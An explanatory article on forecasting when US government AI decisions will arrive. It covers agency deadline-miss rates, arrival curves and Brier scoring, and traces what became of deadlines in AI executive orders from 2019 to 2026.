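# Forecasting When Government Decisions on AI Will Arrive

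## What does it mean to forecast when a decision arrives?

On 11 December 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, aimed at state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The order gave agencies 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to complete three tasks. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of state AI laws it judged onerous and a notice tying broadband money to that list, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to issue a policy statement on AI and consumer protection. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that, as of 24 April, the agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of them.

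Governments often attach dates to AI decisions. Legislators write deadlines into laws, presidents set them as a number of days after signing an order, and officials promise a document by the end of a season. A decision slips when its date passes without it, whether it comes late, the government formally moves the date, or it never comes at all. Forecasting an arrival means estimating, for each date on the calendar, how likely the decision is to be out by then. Forecasters first have to know what kind of decision they are waiting for and which event will count as its arrival, because both can change the forecast by months.

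### Kinds of decision

Agency rules, which are regulations that bind the public, usually come with the most warning. Under the normal process described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), reviews them, perhaps changes the text, and prints the final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. With certain exceptions, the rule cannot take effect until at least 30 days after that. So a rule that an agency has not yet proposed is normally at least 60 days from taking effect, not counting the time the agency spends reviewing comments. Agencies can also issue an interim final rule without a prior proposal, usually taking comments afterwards. The Commerce Department did this in November 2026 for a rule on AI chips, as Dille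 (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets the law or plans to use its powers. It does not legally bind the public, as the Department of Transportation explains in *Background on Guidance*. Agencies need not ask for comments before issuing guidance, so they can release it at any time, with no earlier step for a forecaster to watch. They can still choose to ask for comments, as the FTC did on 1 July 2026 for a proposed policy statement about AI chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

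Tasks under an executive order can end in almost any kind of document, or in none, so the wording of each task matters. In the December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the attorney general has 30 days to "establish" a task force, and Commerce must "publish" its evaluation of state laws. The clock runs from the date of the order, 11 December, and not from its appearance in the Federal Register five days later. One deadline has no fixed date. The Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on AI reporting standards within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list. If Commerce had published on 1 June, the commission would have had until 30 August, but the 90 days don't start until Commerce publishes. The order also includes a standard clause saying that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government,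 so a company or state that wants the FTC's statement cannot sue under the order to get it.

A direct order to a company gives outsiders the least warning. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic received an export control directive on Friday 12 June 2026 to halt foreign access to its most advanced models. There was no proposal or comment period beforehand, and the public learned of the order from the company. The government gave no specific details of its national security concern.

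Legislation needs both chambers of Congress and, normally, the president's signature, so no executive order can set a date for it. Trump's December order could only tell two White House advisers to prepare a legislative recommendation, and it gave them no deadline. In March 2026, while the three duties that had deadlines were still unfinished, the advisers delivered a four-page document that Axios described as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Someone forecasting "the federal AI framework" that spring would have been right or wrong depending on whether they meant those four pages or an act of Congress.

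### When has a decision arrived?

A government decision can be said to arrive when officials announce it, when somebody signs it, when an agency publishes it, or when it comes into force, and these dates can differ. In May 2026 the White House scheduled a ceremony for a second executive order on AI, then postponed it hours before the start. Trump signed the order quietly on 2 June, less than two weeks later. The Washington Times (2026) found that the text had changed in the meantime, and that the signed version expressly rules out any reading of it as a licensing requirement. A forecaster who had counted the announcement as the arrival would have had the date too early and the content slightly wrong.

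That June order produced a harder case. It gave the administration 60 days, until 1 August, to create a voluntary framework for testing powerful AI models before release. On 3 August, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reported that an official had called the framework final but gave no details of its contents. A day later, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies had come to Washington to review the "current draft", that it was unclear whether the text was finished, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still not public on 13 October, 73 days after the deadline, as *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted. Whether it was late depends on whether the deadline applied to finishing the framework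 or publishing it. By the official's account, it was finished within two days of the deadline, and perhaps on time, and a secret framework may well satisfy the order.

Decisions can also arrive in pieces. Arielle Roth, who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had promised Congress guidance by the end of summer 2026 on how states could use the money left in the federal broadband program. The December order attaches its AI condition to this same money. On 3 September the agency published a notice directing some of the remaining $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked service. A spokesperson said that this was the guidance Roth had meant, and that other uses would have to wait until the agency knew what this round would cost. According to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), the steps of that round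 could take up to 97, 90 and 90 days, which adds up to 277. Whether Roth kept her promise depends on whether it covered all of the money or only some of it.

Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by writing down in advance what will count as the decision. These rules are called resolution criteria. For example, a lenient judge could have resolved the question "The FTC issues a policy statement on AI" as yes on 1 July 2026 by counting a proposal, but the wording "The FTC adopts a final policy statement on AI" would have ruled that out.

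### From a date to a curve

Once the event is defined, forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases. Choosing that set, called the reference class, takes judgment. The FTC's statement could be grouped with tasks under executive orders, FTC policy statements, or documents that several offices must clear, and the base rates of these classes may differ. Narrowing the class makes its cases more like the one at hand but may leave only a few examples, which makes the base rate less stable.

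A forecast of when a decision will arrive is better given as an arrival curve than as a single date. The curve gives, for each date t, the probability F(t) that the decision has arrived by then. It starts at zero, never falls, and may level off well below 100%, since the decision may never come. A single date leaves out that possibility and hides how unsure the forecaster is. The curve is also useful to people who care about different dates, such as a company that must decide next week whether to delay a product and a state that must write next year's budget. Some prediction markets use the same form through date ladders, which are sets of contracts on one event with successive deadlines.

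Past cases yield a curve by way of the hazard rate, the chance that a decision arrives in a given period if it has not arrived before. To estimate it, divide the arrivals in the period by the cases still open at its start:

h = arrivals in the period ÷ cases open at the start of the period

One minus the hazard is the chance of getting through the period with no decision. To get through several periods a decision must survive each in turn, so these chances multiply, and the curve is whatever remains:

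F(t) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ), where period k ends at t

### Ten invented tasks

Suppose a president assigns ten tasks on one day, each with a 90-day deadline, and an analyst tracks them until day 150. Agencies deliver four tasks on time and three late, on days 100, 115 and 140. The White House cancels one on day 130, and two are still open on day 150. The cancelled task and the two open ones are censored, meaning that observation of them ended without an arrival.

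| Period | Open at start | Arrivals | Hazard rate | Chance of no arrival so far | Arrival curve F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–90 | 10 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Days 91–120 | 6 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Days 121–150 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.70 |

So on the day of signing, a similar new task has a forecast 40% chance of arriving by the deadline and a 70% chance by day 150. These figures are rough because the last hazard is estimated from four tasks, and one more arrival would have doubled it.

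Now suppose the deadline passes and nothing has come. The forecaster should throw away the part of the curve that has failed to happen and rescale the rest. If the decision has not arrived by day s, the probability that it arrives by a later day t is

P(by t, given not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The numerator is the probability that the decision arrives between the two days, and the denominator is the probability of having heard nothing by day s. On day 90 the chance of arrival by day 150 is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50, down from 0.70 at the signing. On day 120 it is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25. Some decisions in this example may never come, so a long delay doesn't mean that one must come any day now, as people often assume. That reasoning would be sound if every decision eventually came.

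The rule relies on people noticing when a decision arrives. That is a safe assumption for a regulation published in the Federal Register. Silence is much weaker evidence that nothing has arrived in a case like the testing framework of August 2026, which officials may have finished without showing it to anyone outside a few companies.

An analyst who builds a reference class by collecting finished documents will miss the three censored cases, because an unfinished task leaves no document. Four of the remaining seven tasks came on time, so the on-time rate rises from 40% to 57%. The curve reaches 86% by day 120 and 100% by day 150. The error is largest after a missed deadline, when the updating rule gives a 100% chance of arrival by day 150 instead of the 50% that the full count gives. The analyst will also underestimate delays. The three late tasks slipped by 10, 25 and 50 days, an average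 of 28. The two open tasks are already 60 days late, and counting them at 60 days each raises the average to 41, which is a lower bound.

How to count a cancelled task depends on the question. If the White House had cancelled its task on day 119, only three would have been open on day 121. The last hazard would have been 1/3 and the curve would have ended at 73%, although the same seven of the ten tasks arrived. Removing a cancelled task from the count assumes that it would otherwise have had the same chance of arriving as the tasks still open. That is reasonable for estimating how fast agencies finish tasks that nobody cancels. For forecasting whether a decision will be out by a certain day, a cancelled task counts as a no and should stay in the denominator.

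Open cases need different handling when tasks begin on different days, as real ones do. A task from an order signed 120 days ago counts in the first two rows of the table and then drops out, because nobody yet knows what will happen to it after day 120. This method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for patients still alive when a trial ends.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the decision arrives in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

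A forecaster can score a whole curve by checking it at several dates. Suppose a task arrives on day 115. The curve in the table gave 40% by day 90, 60% by day 120 and 70% by day 150, and the outcomes were no, yes and yes. The scores are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.09, an average of 0.14. Someone who trusted the deadline and gave 100% at all three dates would score 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, about 14 should happen. If only nine do, the events happened 45% of the time and the forecaster was overconfident.

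Good calibration does not take much skill, however. Suppose agencies again deliver four of ten new tasks on time. A forecaster who gives each task the base rate of 40% is perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% throughout. Another forecaster gives 80% to five tasks, four of which come on time, and 0% to the other five, none of which do. He is just as well calibrated, but he scores (4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.08 because he knew which tasks were more likely to come on time. An official's promise, a leak or a market price is useful to a forecaster only if it adds this kind of knowledge about individual tasks.

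## How often do US agencies miss deadlines set by Congress?

US federal agencies miss about half of the deadlines that Congress writes into law, and under one environmental law they missed nearly nine in ten. None of these figures concerns AI, but they are a sensible place to start because Congress has set deadlines for decades, long enough for researchers to see whether agencies met them.

### The counts

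The broadest count is *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), which Atherley wrote for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He found about 4,320 deadlines for 1995 to 2014 in the Unified Agenda, the government's regularly updated list of the rules its agencies are working on. He kept the 2,684 that called for a proposed or final rule and had usable dates. Agencies met 47.4% of these and missed more than 1,400, meaning that they had not completed the required step by the deadline. Atherley sometimes gave agencies the benefit of the doubt. He counted an interim final rule as a final one, and where the Agenda listed only a month, he assumed that the agency acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th.

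He also reports two smaller counts from 2012. Public Citizen, a liberal advocacy group, looked at 159 rules that were subject to deadlines in 2011 and found that agencies had failed to complete 78% of the required actions on time. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, found that agencies had missed 47% of the deadlines associated with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

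The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the worst record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 338 EPA deadlines that fell before April 2005 under three parts of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments (*Clean Air Act*, 2005). EPA met 37 of them, finished the required work late for 256, and had not finished it for the other 45. An earlier GAO report, *Air Pollution* (2000), covered more of the same law. Of the 247 actions with deadlines that EPA had completed by then, 198 were late.

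| Count | Deadlines covered | Cases | What counted as a miss | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atherley | All agencies, 1995–2014 | 2,684 | Step not complete by the date; cases without usable dates left out | 53% |
| Public Citizen | Rules under a deadline in 2011 | 159 | Action not complete in time | 78% |
| American Action Forum | Affordable Care Act, to June 2012 | – | Deadline missed | 47% |
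| GAO (2000) | Clean Air Act amendments, to February 2000 | 247 | Completed late | 80% |
| GAO (2005) | Three parts of the same amendments, to April 2005 | 338 | Completed late or still unfinished | 89% |

### Why the counts disagree

The share of deadlines missed can change by more than ten points depending on how unfinished rules are counted. Of the 338 actions in the 2005 report, 256 were finished late and 45 were unfinished. Dividing the 256 by all 338 gives 76%. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, NYU Law Review, 2025) repeats that figure. Leaving out the unfinished actions gives 87%. A forecaster should count them as misses, since all 45 had passed their deadlines, and this gives 89%.

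The same problem probably affects Atherley's count. He began with nearly 3,800 deadlines for proposed or final rules and dropped about 1,100, many of them because the Agenda lacked a date for the deadline or for the agency's action. Rules that agencies abandoned have no completion date, so some may be among the dropped cases. The share of deadlines met would be 34% if agencies missed all the dropped deadlines and 63% if they met them all. The true share is probably below 47%.

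The choice of years matters even more. Agencies met over 70% of their 188 deadlines in 2000 but fewer than 35% of their 180 deadlines in 2011. Since the number of deadlines was similar, the drop probably came from what Congress was asking for. The Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010, both required complex new rules within a short time. Public Citizen's 78% comes from 2011, which explains much of its distance from the overall 53%. The American Action Forum's 47% is harder to explain, because the Department of Health and Human Services, which had more deadlines than any other agency, missed about 64% of those from 2009 to 2012 in Atherley's data. The Forum may have counted tasks other than rules, or counted before the Affordable Care Act's harder deadlines fell due.

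EPA has the worst record in one count and the best in another. Atherley found that it met 64.5% of its deadlines, the highest share among the ten agencies with the most deadlines, while GAO's figures put the share at 11%. They can both be right because they cover different deadlines. GAO tracked only the Clean Air Act, which gave EPA hundreds of new tasks at once, and some of those deadlines fell in the early 1990s, before Atherley's count begins. Atherley's figure also includes routine deadlines, such as periodic reviews. For forecasting the first rules under a large new AI law, the Clean Air Act figure is a better guide than EPA's average.

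Five of the ten busiest agencies, including the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, met only 39% to 41% of their deadlines. The Commerce Department, which wrote the AI chip rule of November 2026, met between 52% and 66% of its deadlines in each presidential term from 1996 to 2012.

Public Citizen counted missed deadlines to support its case for stronger safeguards, and Atherley did so to support a proposal that Congress create an office to track deadlines. Atherley also relied on due dates that agencies report themselves. GAO's data is the most reliable because EPA officials checked its list of requirements and EPA generally agreed with the findings, but the data covers only one agency and one law.

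### How late the late ones are

The usual source for how long delays last is Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), which also uses the Unified Agenda. Wu quotes its finding that agencies completed actions an average of 386 days after the deadline, and significant actions an average of 508 days after. These averages are fairly precise, with standard errors of 17 and 49 days, but they don't show how the delays are distributed and cover only completed actions.

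The 2005 GAO report is more useful here because it sorts the late actions by length of delay. From its numbers one can build an arrival curve and the hazard rate for each year after the deadline:

| Time of completion | Actions | Still open at start of period | Hazard rate | Complete so far, of 338 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the deadline | 37 | 338 | 11% | 11% |
| Up to 12 months late | 75 | 301 | 25% | 33% |
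| 13–24 months late | 87 | 226 | 38% | 59% |
| 25–36 months late | 56 | 139 | 40% | 75% |
| More than 36 months late | 38 | 83 | – | 87% |
| Unfinished in April 2005 | 45 | – | – | – |

EPA had completed half of the actions by roughly 20 months after their deadlines. An action that had just missed its deadline had a 25% chance of being completed within a year, 54% within two years and 72% within three.

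The hazard rate rose in the second year after the deadline and held steady in the third. One likely reason is that rules take a long time to write, so an agency that publishes its proposal around the deadline would normally finish in the second year.

The later hazards are, if anything, too low. Of the 45 unfinished actions, 19 were health-risk reviews due eight years after EPA set each emissions standard. Some had probably been overdue for only a year or two, but the table treats all 19 as open for the whole period. Excluding them raises the three hazards to 27%, 42% and 47%.

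EPA came closer to meeting its deadlines on simpler work. In the acid rain programme, which covered a limited number of plants in one industry, it met 8 of 26 deadlines, and its late actions were 15 months overdue on average. In the programme for hazardous air pollutants, which involved 174 categories of source, it met 13 of 229, and its late actions were 25 months overdue on average.

Some delays last more than a decade. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) describes the REAL ID Act of 2005, which required federal agencies to stop accepting noncompliant driver's licences on 11 May 2008. The Department of Homeland Security later set enforcement for 7 May 2025, almost 17 years after the original date.

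### Why agencies run late

Congress sets some deadlines that are too short to meet. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a Public Citizen finding that an economically significant rule (broadly, one with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million) takes about two and a half years on average from the time an agency first lists it, and almost four years at EPA. Yet Atherley found that Congress surprisingly often demands action within two years. According to research he cites, the step from proposal to final rule alone takes 500 to 600 days. An agency given one year to write a major rule will therefore usually miss the deadline, even if it starts immediately.

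Dodd-Frank is the extreme case. According to Wu, Congress gave agencies one year to issue more than 400 rules. By May 2023, almost 13 years after the law passed, they had written 224, and not all of those were final.

The comment period takes up only part of the time. EPA officials told GAO they had put a lot of effort into consulting affected groups before issuing rules. One early rule on hazardous pollutants involved long negotiations among the agency, industry groups, a labour union and environmental groups, and came out ten months late. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also reviews significant rules, and for a time it reviewed most clean air rules. In a 1995 GAO report, EPA officials estimated that ending OMB's review of minor rules could save several days to six months per rule.

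Agencies also have too much to do at once. EPA left unfinished 15 rules on fumes from consumer and commercial products, such as household cleaners, because it had moved its effort to hazardous pollutants. Lawsuits over rules it had already issued took up staff time that could have gone to new rules.

Lack of resources doesn't fully explain the delays, though. Yackee and Yackee's *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016) found that Interior Department agencies kept issuing rules that Congress had merely allowed while rules that Congress had ordered went unwritten, in some cases for 20 years or more. Interior evidently had staff to write rules but used them on other rules. Yackee and Yackee suggest that an agency may not share the goals of the law it is supposed to carry out, although they can't rule out that oversight by courts and the White House also slows the work.

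Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, found that rules move significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts are more inclined to disagree with the agency, and that the complexity of the rules does not explain this. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) studied all the rules with statutory deadlines in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2012. They argue that managers choose which rules to finish first within staffing and political limits, and consider the political calendar as well as the legal deadline when weighing a delay. Agencies often missed the legal deadline but still issued the rule before the next major election. So for a late rule that the current administration wants, the next election may be a better guide to timing than the date Congress set.

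*A Race for the Regs* found that, from 1997 to 2014, agencies finalised rules faster when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and faster still when those rules had statutory deadlines. The paper's explanation is that allies want to lock in their policies before they lose power.

### What happens after a missed deadline

Very little happens automatically when an agency misses a deadline. The agency normally keeps its power to act, so a late rule is still valid. Wu explains that the Supreme Court reads such deadlines as meant to make agencies act faster, and that taking away an agency's authority for being late would defeat that purpose.

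Anyone harmed by the delay can sue. The Administrative Procedure Act, the basic law on how agencies work, lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If there is no deadline, courts usually defer to the agency and weigh the length of the delay, the harm it does and the agency's other priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. If the agency has missed a deadline, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit orders it to act, while the one for the District of Columbia treats the missed date as one factor among several, according to Sylvester. The District of Columbia court's approach matters more in practice because many laws send challenges there, often exclusively. Under either approach, a judge can tell an agency to issue a rule but not what to put in it.

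Agencies are much more likely to meet deadlines set by courts than those set by statute. Atherley found just under 600 court-set deadlines in the same period, and agencies met nearly 80% of them, compared with 47% of statutory deadlines. This gap exaggerates the effect of a court date, because more than 500 of the court-set deadlines applied to EPA and the Interior Department, which also did best on statutory deadlines. EPA met nearly 90% of its court-set deadlines and 64.5% of its statutory ones, a difference of about 25 percentage points. Court-set deadlines may also be more realistic, because the agency often has a say in them.

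The rule on hexavalent chromium, a toxic compound in industrial dyes, went through all of this without a deadline from Congress. A union and Public Citizen petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for limits in 1993. They sued over the delay in 1997 and lost. Public Citizen sued again in 2002 with another union, and the court ordered OSHA to proceed. The parties then settled on a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by late February 2006, and OSHA met both dates. OSHA had made little progress for almost a decade, then finished the rule in a little over three years. A forecaster following an overdue rule should check whether anyone has sued, and above all whether there is a court-approved schedule.

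Congress can also write a penalty into the law, called a hammer provision. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, the Food and Drug Administration's proposed food label rules would become final if it did not finish the rules within 24 months. With such a provision, the forecast barely depends on how fast the agency works. These provisions seem to be rare, at least at the Department of the Interior, where Yackee and Yackee found none in 390 statutes passed between 1947 and 1987.

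Agencies also have a reason to be late rather than rush, since a rushed rule may be struck down in court, while a late agency usually risks only an order to finish. Gersen and O'Connell wrote that some courts review a rule less strictly when the agency worked under a deadline, but Wu searched federal appeals decisions up to March 2024 and found only two out of 103 that suggested this. To change the incentive, Wu proposes relaxing court review for agencies that meet their deadlines, and accepts that some of the resulting rules would be worse.

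### Do deadlines make any difference?

An article in Washington Monthly called deadlines "essentially nonbinding" because an agency faces few consequences as long as it can show that it is working on the rule. The figures above lend this some support, but they show only that agencies miss deadlines. A rule that arrives a year late might have taken even longer without a deadline.

Gersen and O'Connell compared rules with and without deadlines and found that deadlines sped up rulemaking by around 100 days on average, with only a modest effect at many agencies. That is about a quarter of agencies' average overrun of 386 days. Congress tends to put deadlines on more important rules, which could bias the comparison in either direction. These rules may get more attention, which would make deadlines look more effective than they are, or take more work, which would hide some of their effect. They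 also found that agencies use interim final rules more often under deadlines, so some of the time saved may come from skipping the comment period.

Deadlines may have more effect on whether an agency issues a rule at all. Of the 390 Interior statutes that Yackee and Yackee studied, only 160 (41%) led to a final rule, even though they counted any final rule that cited the statute. The share was 63% where Congress had ordered a rule and 36% where it had only allowed one. In one of their models, a deadline raised the chance of a final rule from 39% to 60% with other factors held at their averages. However, only 27 of the statutes had a deadline and the effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so its size is uncertain.

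Yackee and Yackee's data also suggest that a statute with no proposed rule after about three years will probably never get one. Where Interior did act, it published its first proposal a median of 19 months after the law passed. Older statutes, which had at least ten years to produce a proposal, did so at nearly the same rate as the full set (42% against 41%). By contrast, an overdue action under the Clean Air Act was still more likely to arrive in its third year than in its first. The difference probably arises because most of the Interior statutes only allowed the department to write rules, while EPA had legal duties with deadlines and people ready to sue over them.

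Once an agency has published a proposal, the odds change again. About 80% of Interior's proposed rules became final.

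## How often do deadlines in AI executive orders slip?

Since January 2025, President Trump's executive orders on AI have set at least eight deadlines whose outcomes outsiders can trace. Agencies met one, apparently finished four more tasks within three weeks after the deadline, and have left three undone for almost nine months. The Biden administration said it had met every deadline in the first 180 days of its October 2023 AI order, but Stanford University researchers could confirm only 71% of them. Agencies met 47% of deadlines set by Congress. One might expect them to do better on executive orders, because a president supervises most of the officials responsible and the White House can ask them beforehand how long the work will take.

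### The orders of 2019 and 2020

Trump's first AI order, in February 2019, gave OMB until August of that year to publish a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI. OMB issued it on 17 November 2020, 465 days late. The order also told agencies to publish plans for following the memorandum. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that only 5 of the 40 agencies covered did so.

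A second order, in December 2020, gave the Office of Personnel Management 45 days to list the government's staff rotation programmes and work out how they could bring AI experts into agencies. The office still had not done this in December 2023, when GAO audited agencies' compliance with AI requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the office had finished by July 2025. The audit made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on overdue or incomplete work, and agencies had carried out four of them (about 11%) by July 2025, 19 months later.

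Stanford researchers searched more than 200 federal agencies for evidence of how they had carried out the two orders and a related 2020 law. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes the result as "weak and inconsistent implementation". The researchers could see only public documents, so they could not distinguish an agency that kept its plan internal from one that wrote nothing. The 5 out of 40 is still a fair count of misses, because agencies were required to publish their plans.

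### The 150 tasks of October 2023

President Biden's order was much larger. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements, 108 of them with deadlines. Nearly a fifth of those deadlines fell within 90 days and 94% within a year. The researchers suggested that the deadlines may have been short because agencies had already started many of the tasks and because the White House wanted them finished before a new president could revoke the order.

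Stanford published a tracker with a row for each required task. Each row gives the responsible agency, the due date, and the task's status according to the White House, the agency and the researchers. The researchers marked a task "implemented" only if they found public evidence of full completion other than the White House's fact sheet. They marked it "in progress" if it was partly done, if the extent of the work was unclear, or if it required continuing action. They marked all other tasks "not verifiably implemented".

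On 29 January 2024, a day after the 90-day mark, the White House listed 29 completed actions, including all 21 requirements due by then. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked the 21 against evidence available on 8 February. It verified 11 as implemented (52%), found 8 in progress (38%), and found no conclusive evidence for the other 2 (10%).

Those figures put the on-time rate anywhere from 52% to 100%, depending mostly on how the eight tasks in progress are counted. One of them was the Commerce Department's duty to make developers of powerful AI models report on their training and safety tests. The White House called it implemented. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply, and because the duty to collect reports was ongoing. The question "Will Commerce start requiring reports by 28 January?" would probably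 have resolved as yes. Another was a State Department task on visas for AI experts. The department had started a pilot programme for renewing visas inside the United States, but the order also required it to keep enough visa appointments available. For one of the two unconfirmed tasks, the fact sheet was the only evidence that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group.

At the 180-day mark, the White House said agencies had completed all 69 tasks due by then, and Stanford confirmed 49 of them (71%). The true rate was probably higher than 71%. GAO, which can ask agencies for internal documents, examined 13 tasks due in March 2024 and found that all had been fully implemented. But GAO chose tasks about management and hiring, which are likely to be easier than most, so its finding doesn't show that the White House was right about all 69.

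One of the March tasks shows how much a president's attention can change the timing. The AI in Government Act of 2020 ordered OMB to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI. GAO found in December 2023 that OMB still had not done so, more than two years after the legal deadline. Biden's order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and OMB issued it on day 150, 28 March 2024.

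That guidance gave agencies until late September 2024 to publish a plan for complying with it or a statement that they did not use AI. Wang and colleagues checked on 20 October. Of the 24 largest agencies, 19 had published on time and the other five within several weeks. Of 11 other large agencies, which are independent of the cabinet departments, three had published on time, three within weeks, and five not at all. In total, 22 of the 35 were on time (63%) and 30 had published by 20 October (86%). Only 25 of the other 231 agencies the researchers searched had published anything. Whether an agency meets a government-wide deadline evidently depends a lot on its size.

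### Tasks still open when a president revokes the order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. A task still open that day can be counted differently depending on when it was due.

If a deadline passed before the revocation and the task was unfinished, the agency still missed it. For example, an unfinished task due on 26 July 2024 was 178 days late when Trump took office. It counts as a miss in the on-time, 30-day and 90-day shares, but is censored at day 178 in the 180-day share.

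If a task's deadline fell after 20 January 2025, the agency could not have missed it, so the task doesn't belong in the on-time rate. It still counts as a no in a forecast of whether the document will ever appear.

Another problem is that Stanford's researchers last updated their tracker on 18 June 2024, seven months before the revocation. It then listed as "in progress" two companion guides on generative AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write by 26 July. NIST published both on 26 July, but an analyst who treated the tracker as a record of how things stood in January 2025 would count them as missed deadlines. For any task that appears only in the tracker, the analyst knows the status only up to 18 June.

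### The orders since January 2025

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed a replacement order with two main tasks that had deadlines. OMB had 60 days to revise Biden's memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and it issued the new versions on 3 April, ten days late. The president's advisers had 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an AI Action Plan to him. The White House published the plan on 23 July, but the advisers may have submitted it on time.

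GAO's 2025 review of five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents found 94 AI requirements that, as of July 2025, applied across the government or affected all of it. GAO lists who must do what and how often, but leaves out requirements whose work was already complete. The list is therefore useful for finding deadlines but can't be used to calculate an on-time rate.

One deadline on GAO's list comes from a July 2025 order that requires the AI models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB had until 20 November 2025 to tell agencies how to buy such models, and did so on 11 December, 21 days late. A partial government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November may account for the delay.

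The order of 2 June 2026 produced the voluntary testing framework, which Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) also describes. In the table below, the framework counts as finished by 3 August, when an official called it final. Trump's order of 29 September 2026 is too recent to include in the count below. Any 90-day task in that order is due on 28 December.

### What happened to the duties of 11 March 2026

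The December 2025 order on state AI laws has the worst record. Its first task was easy, and the attorney general finished it a day early by setting up a task force on 9 January 2026 to sue states over their AI laws. The task force had filed no lawsuits by the time Baker Botts published *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026), partly because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify the laws first.

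Commerce has still not published its list. White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) requires the department to consult four White House advisers on it. In May, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described the list as stalled. It was still missing on 22 June, according to a commentary by the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), and no sign of it has appeared since.

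The Justice Department got into court without the Commerce list by joining a lawsuit against Colorado. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had sued the state on 9 April to block its AI law. The department joined the case two weeks later, and on the same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement entirely. This gave the administration much of what it wanted against its best-known target.

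Commerce's other duty was to issue the notice tying broadband money to state AI laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of Commerce that runs the programme, announced on 6 March that it would miss the date. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that the agency said it wanted to review comments and hear from state officials at a meeting the following week. That suggested a short delay, but the notice came out on 3 September and covered only new broadband connections. Later guidance will have to specify which states lose access to funding because of "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

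The agency's schedule gives a rough idea of when that might be. States and local challengers have until 9 December 2026 to settle which homes and businesses qualify. The agency then approves the lists and caps each state's spending, and could soon afterwards know enough about the cost to write the guidance. If it waits for the full 277 days of the new round, the date would be 7 June 2027, 453 days after the original deadline.

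The FTC came closest to finishing. Its spokesman told Axios on 24 April that the policy statement would come out "very soon". The FTC (2026) released a proposed version 68 days later, by a vote of 2–0, and took comments until 31 July. Its chairman said the comments would help it write a final policy. The commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

With no list from Commerce, the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days have not started.

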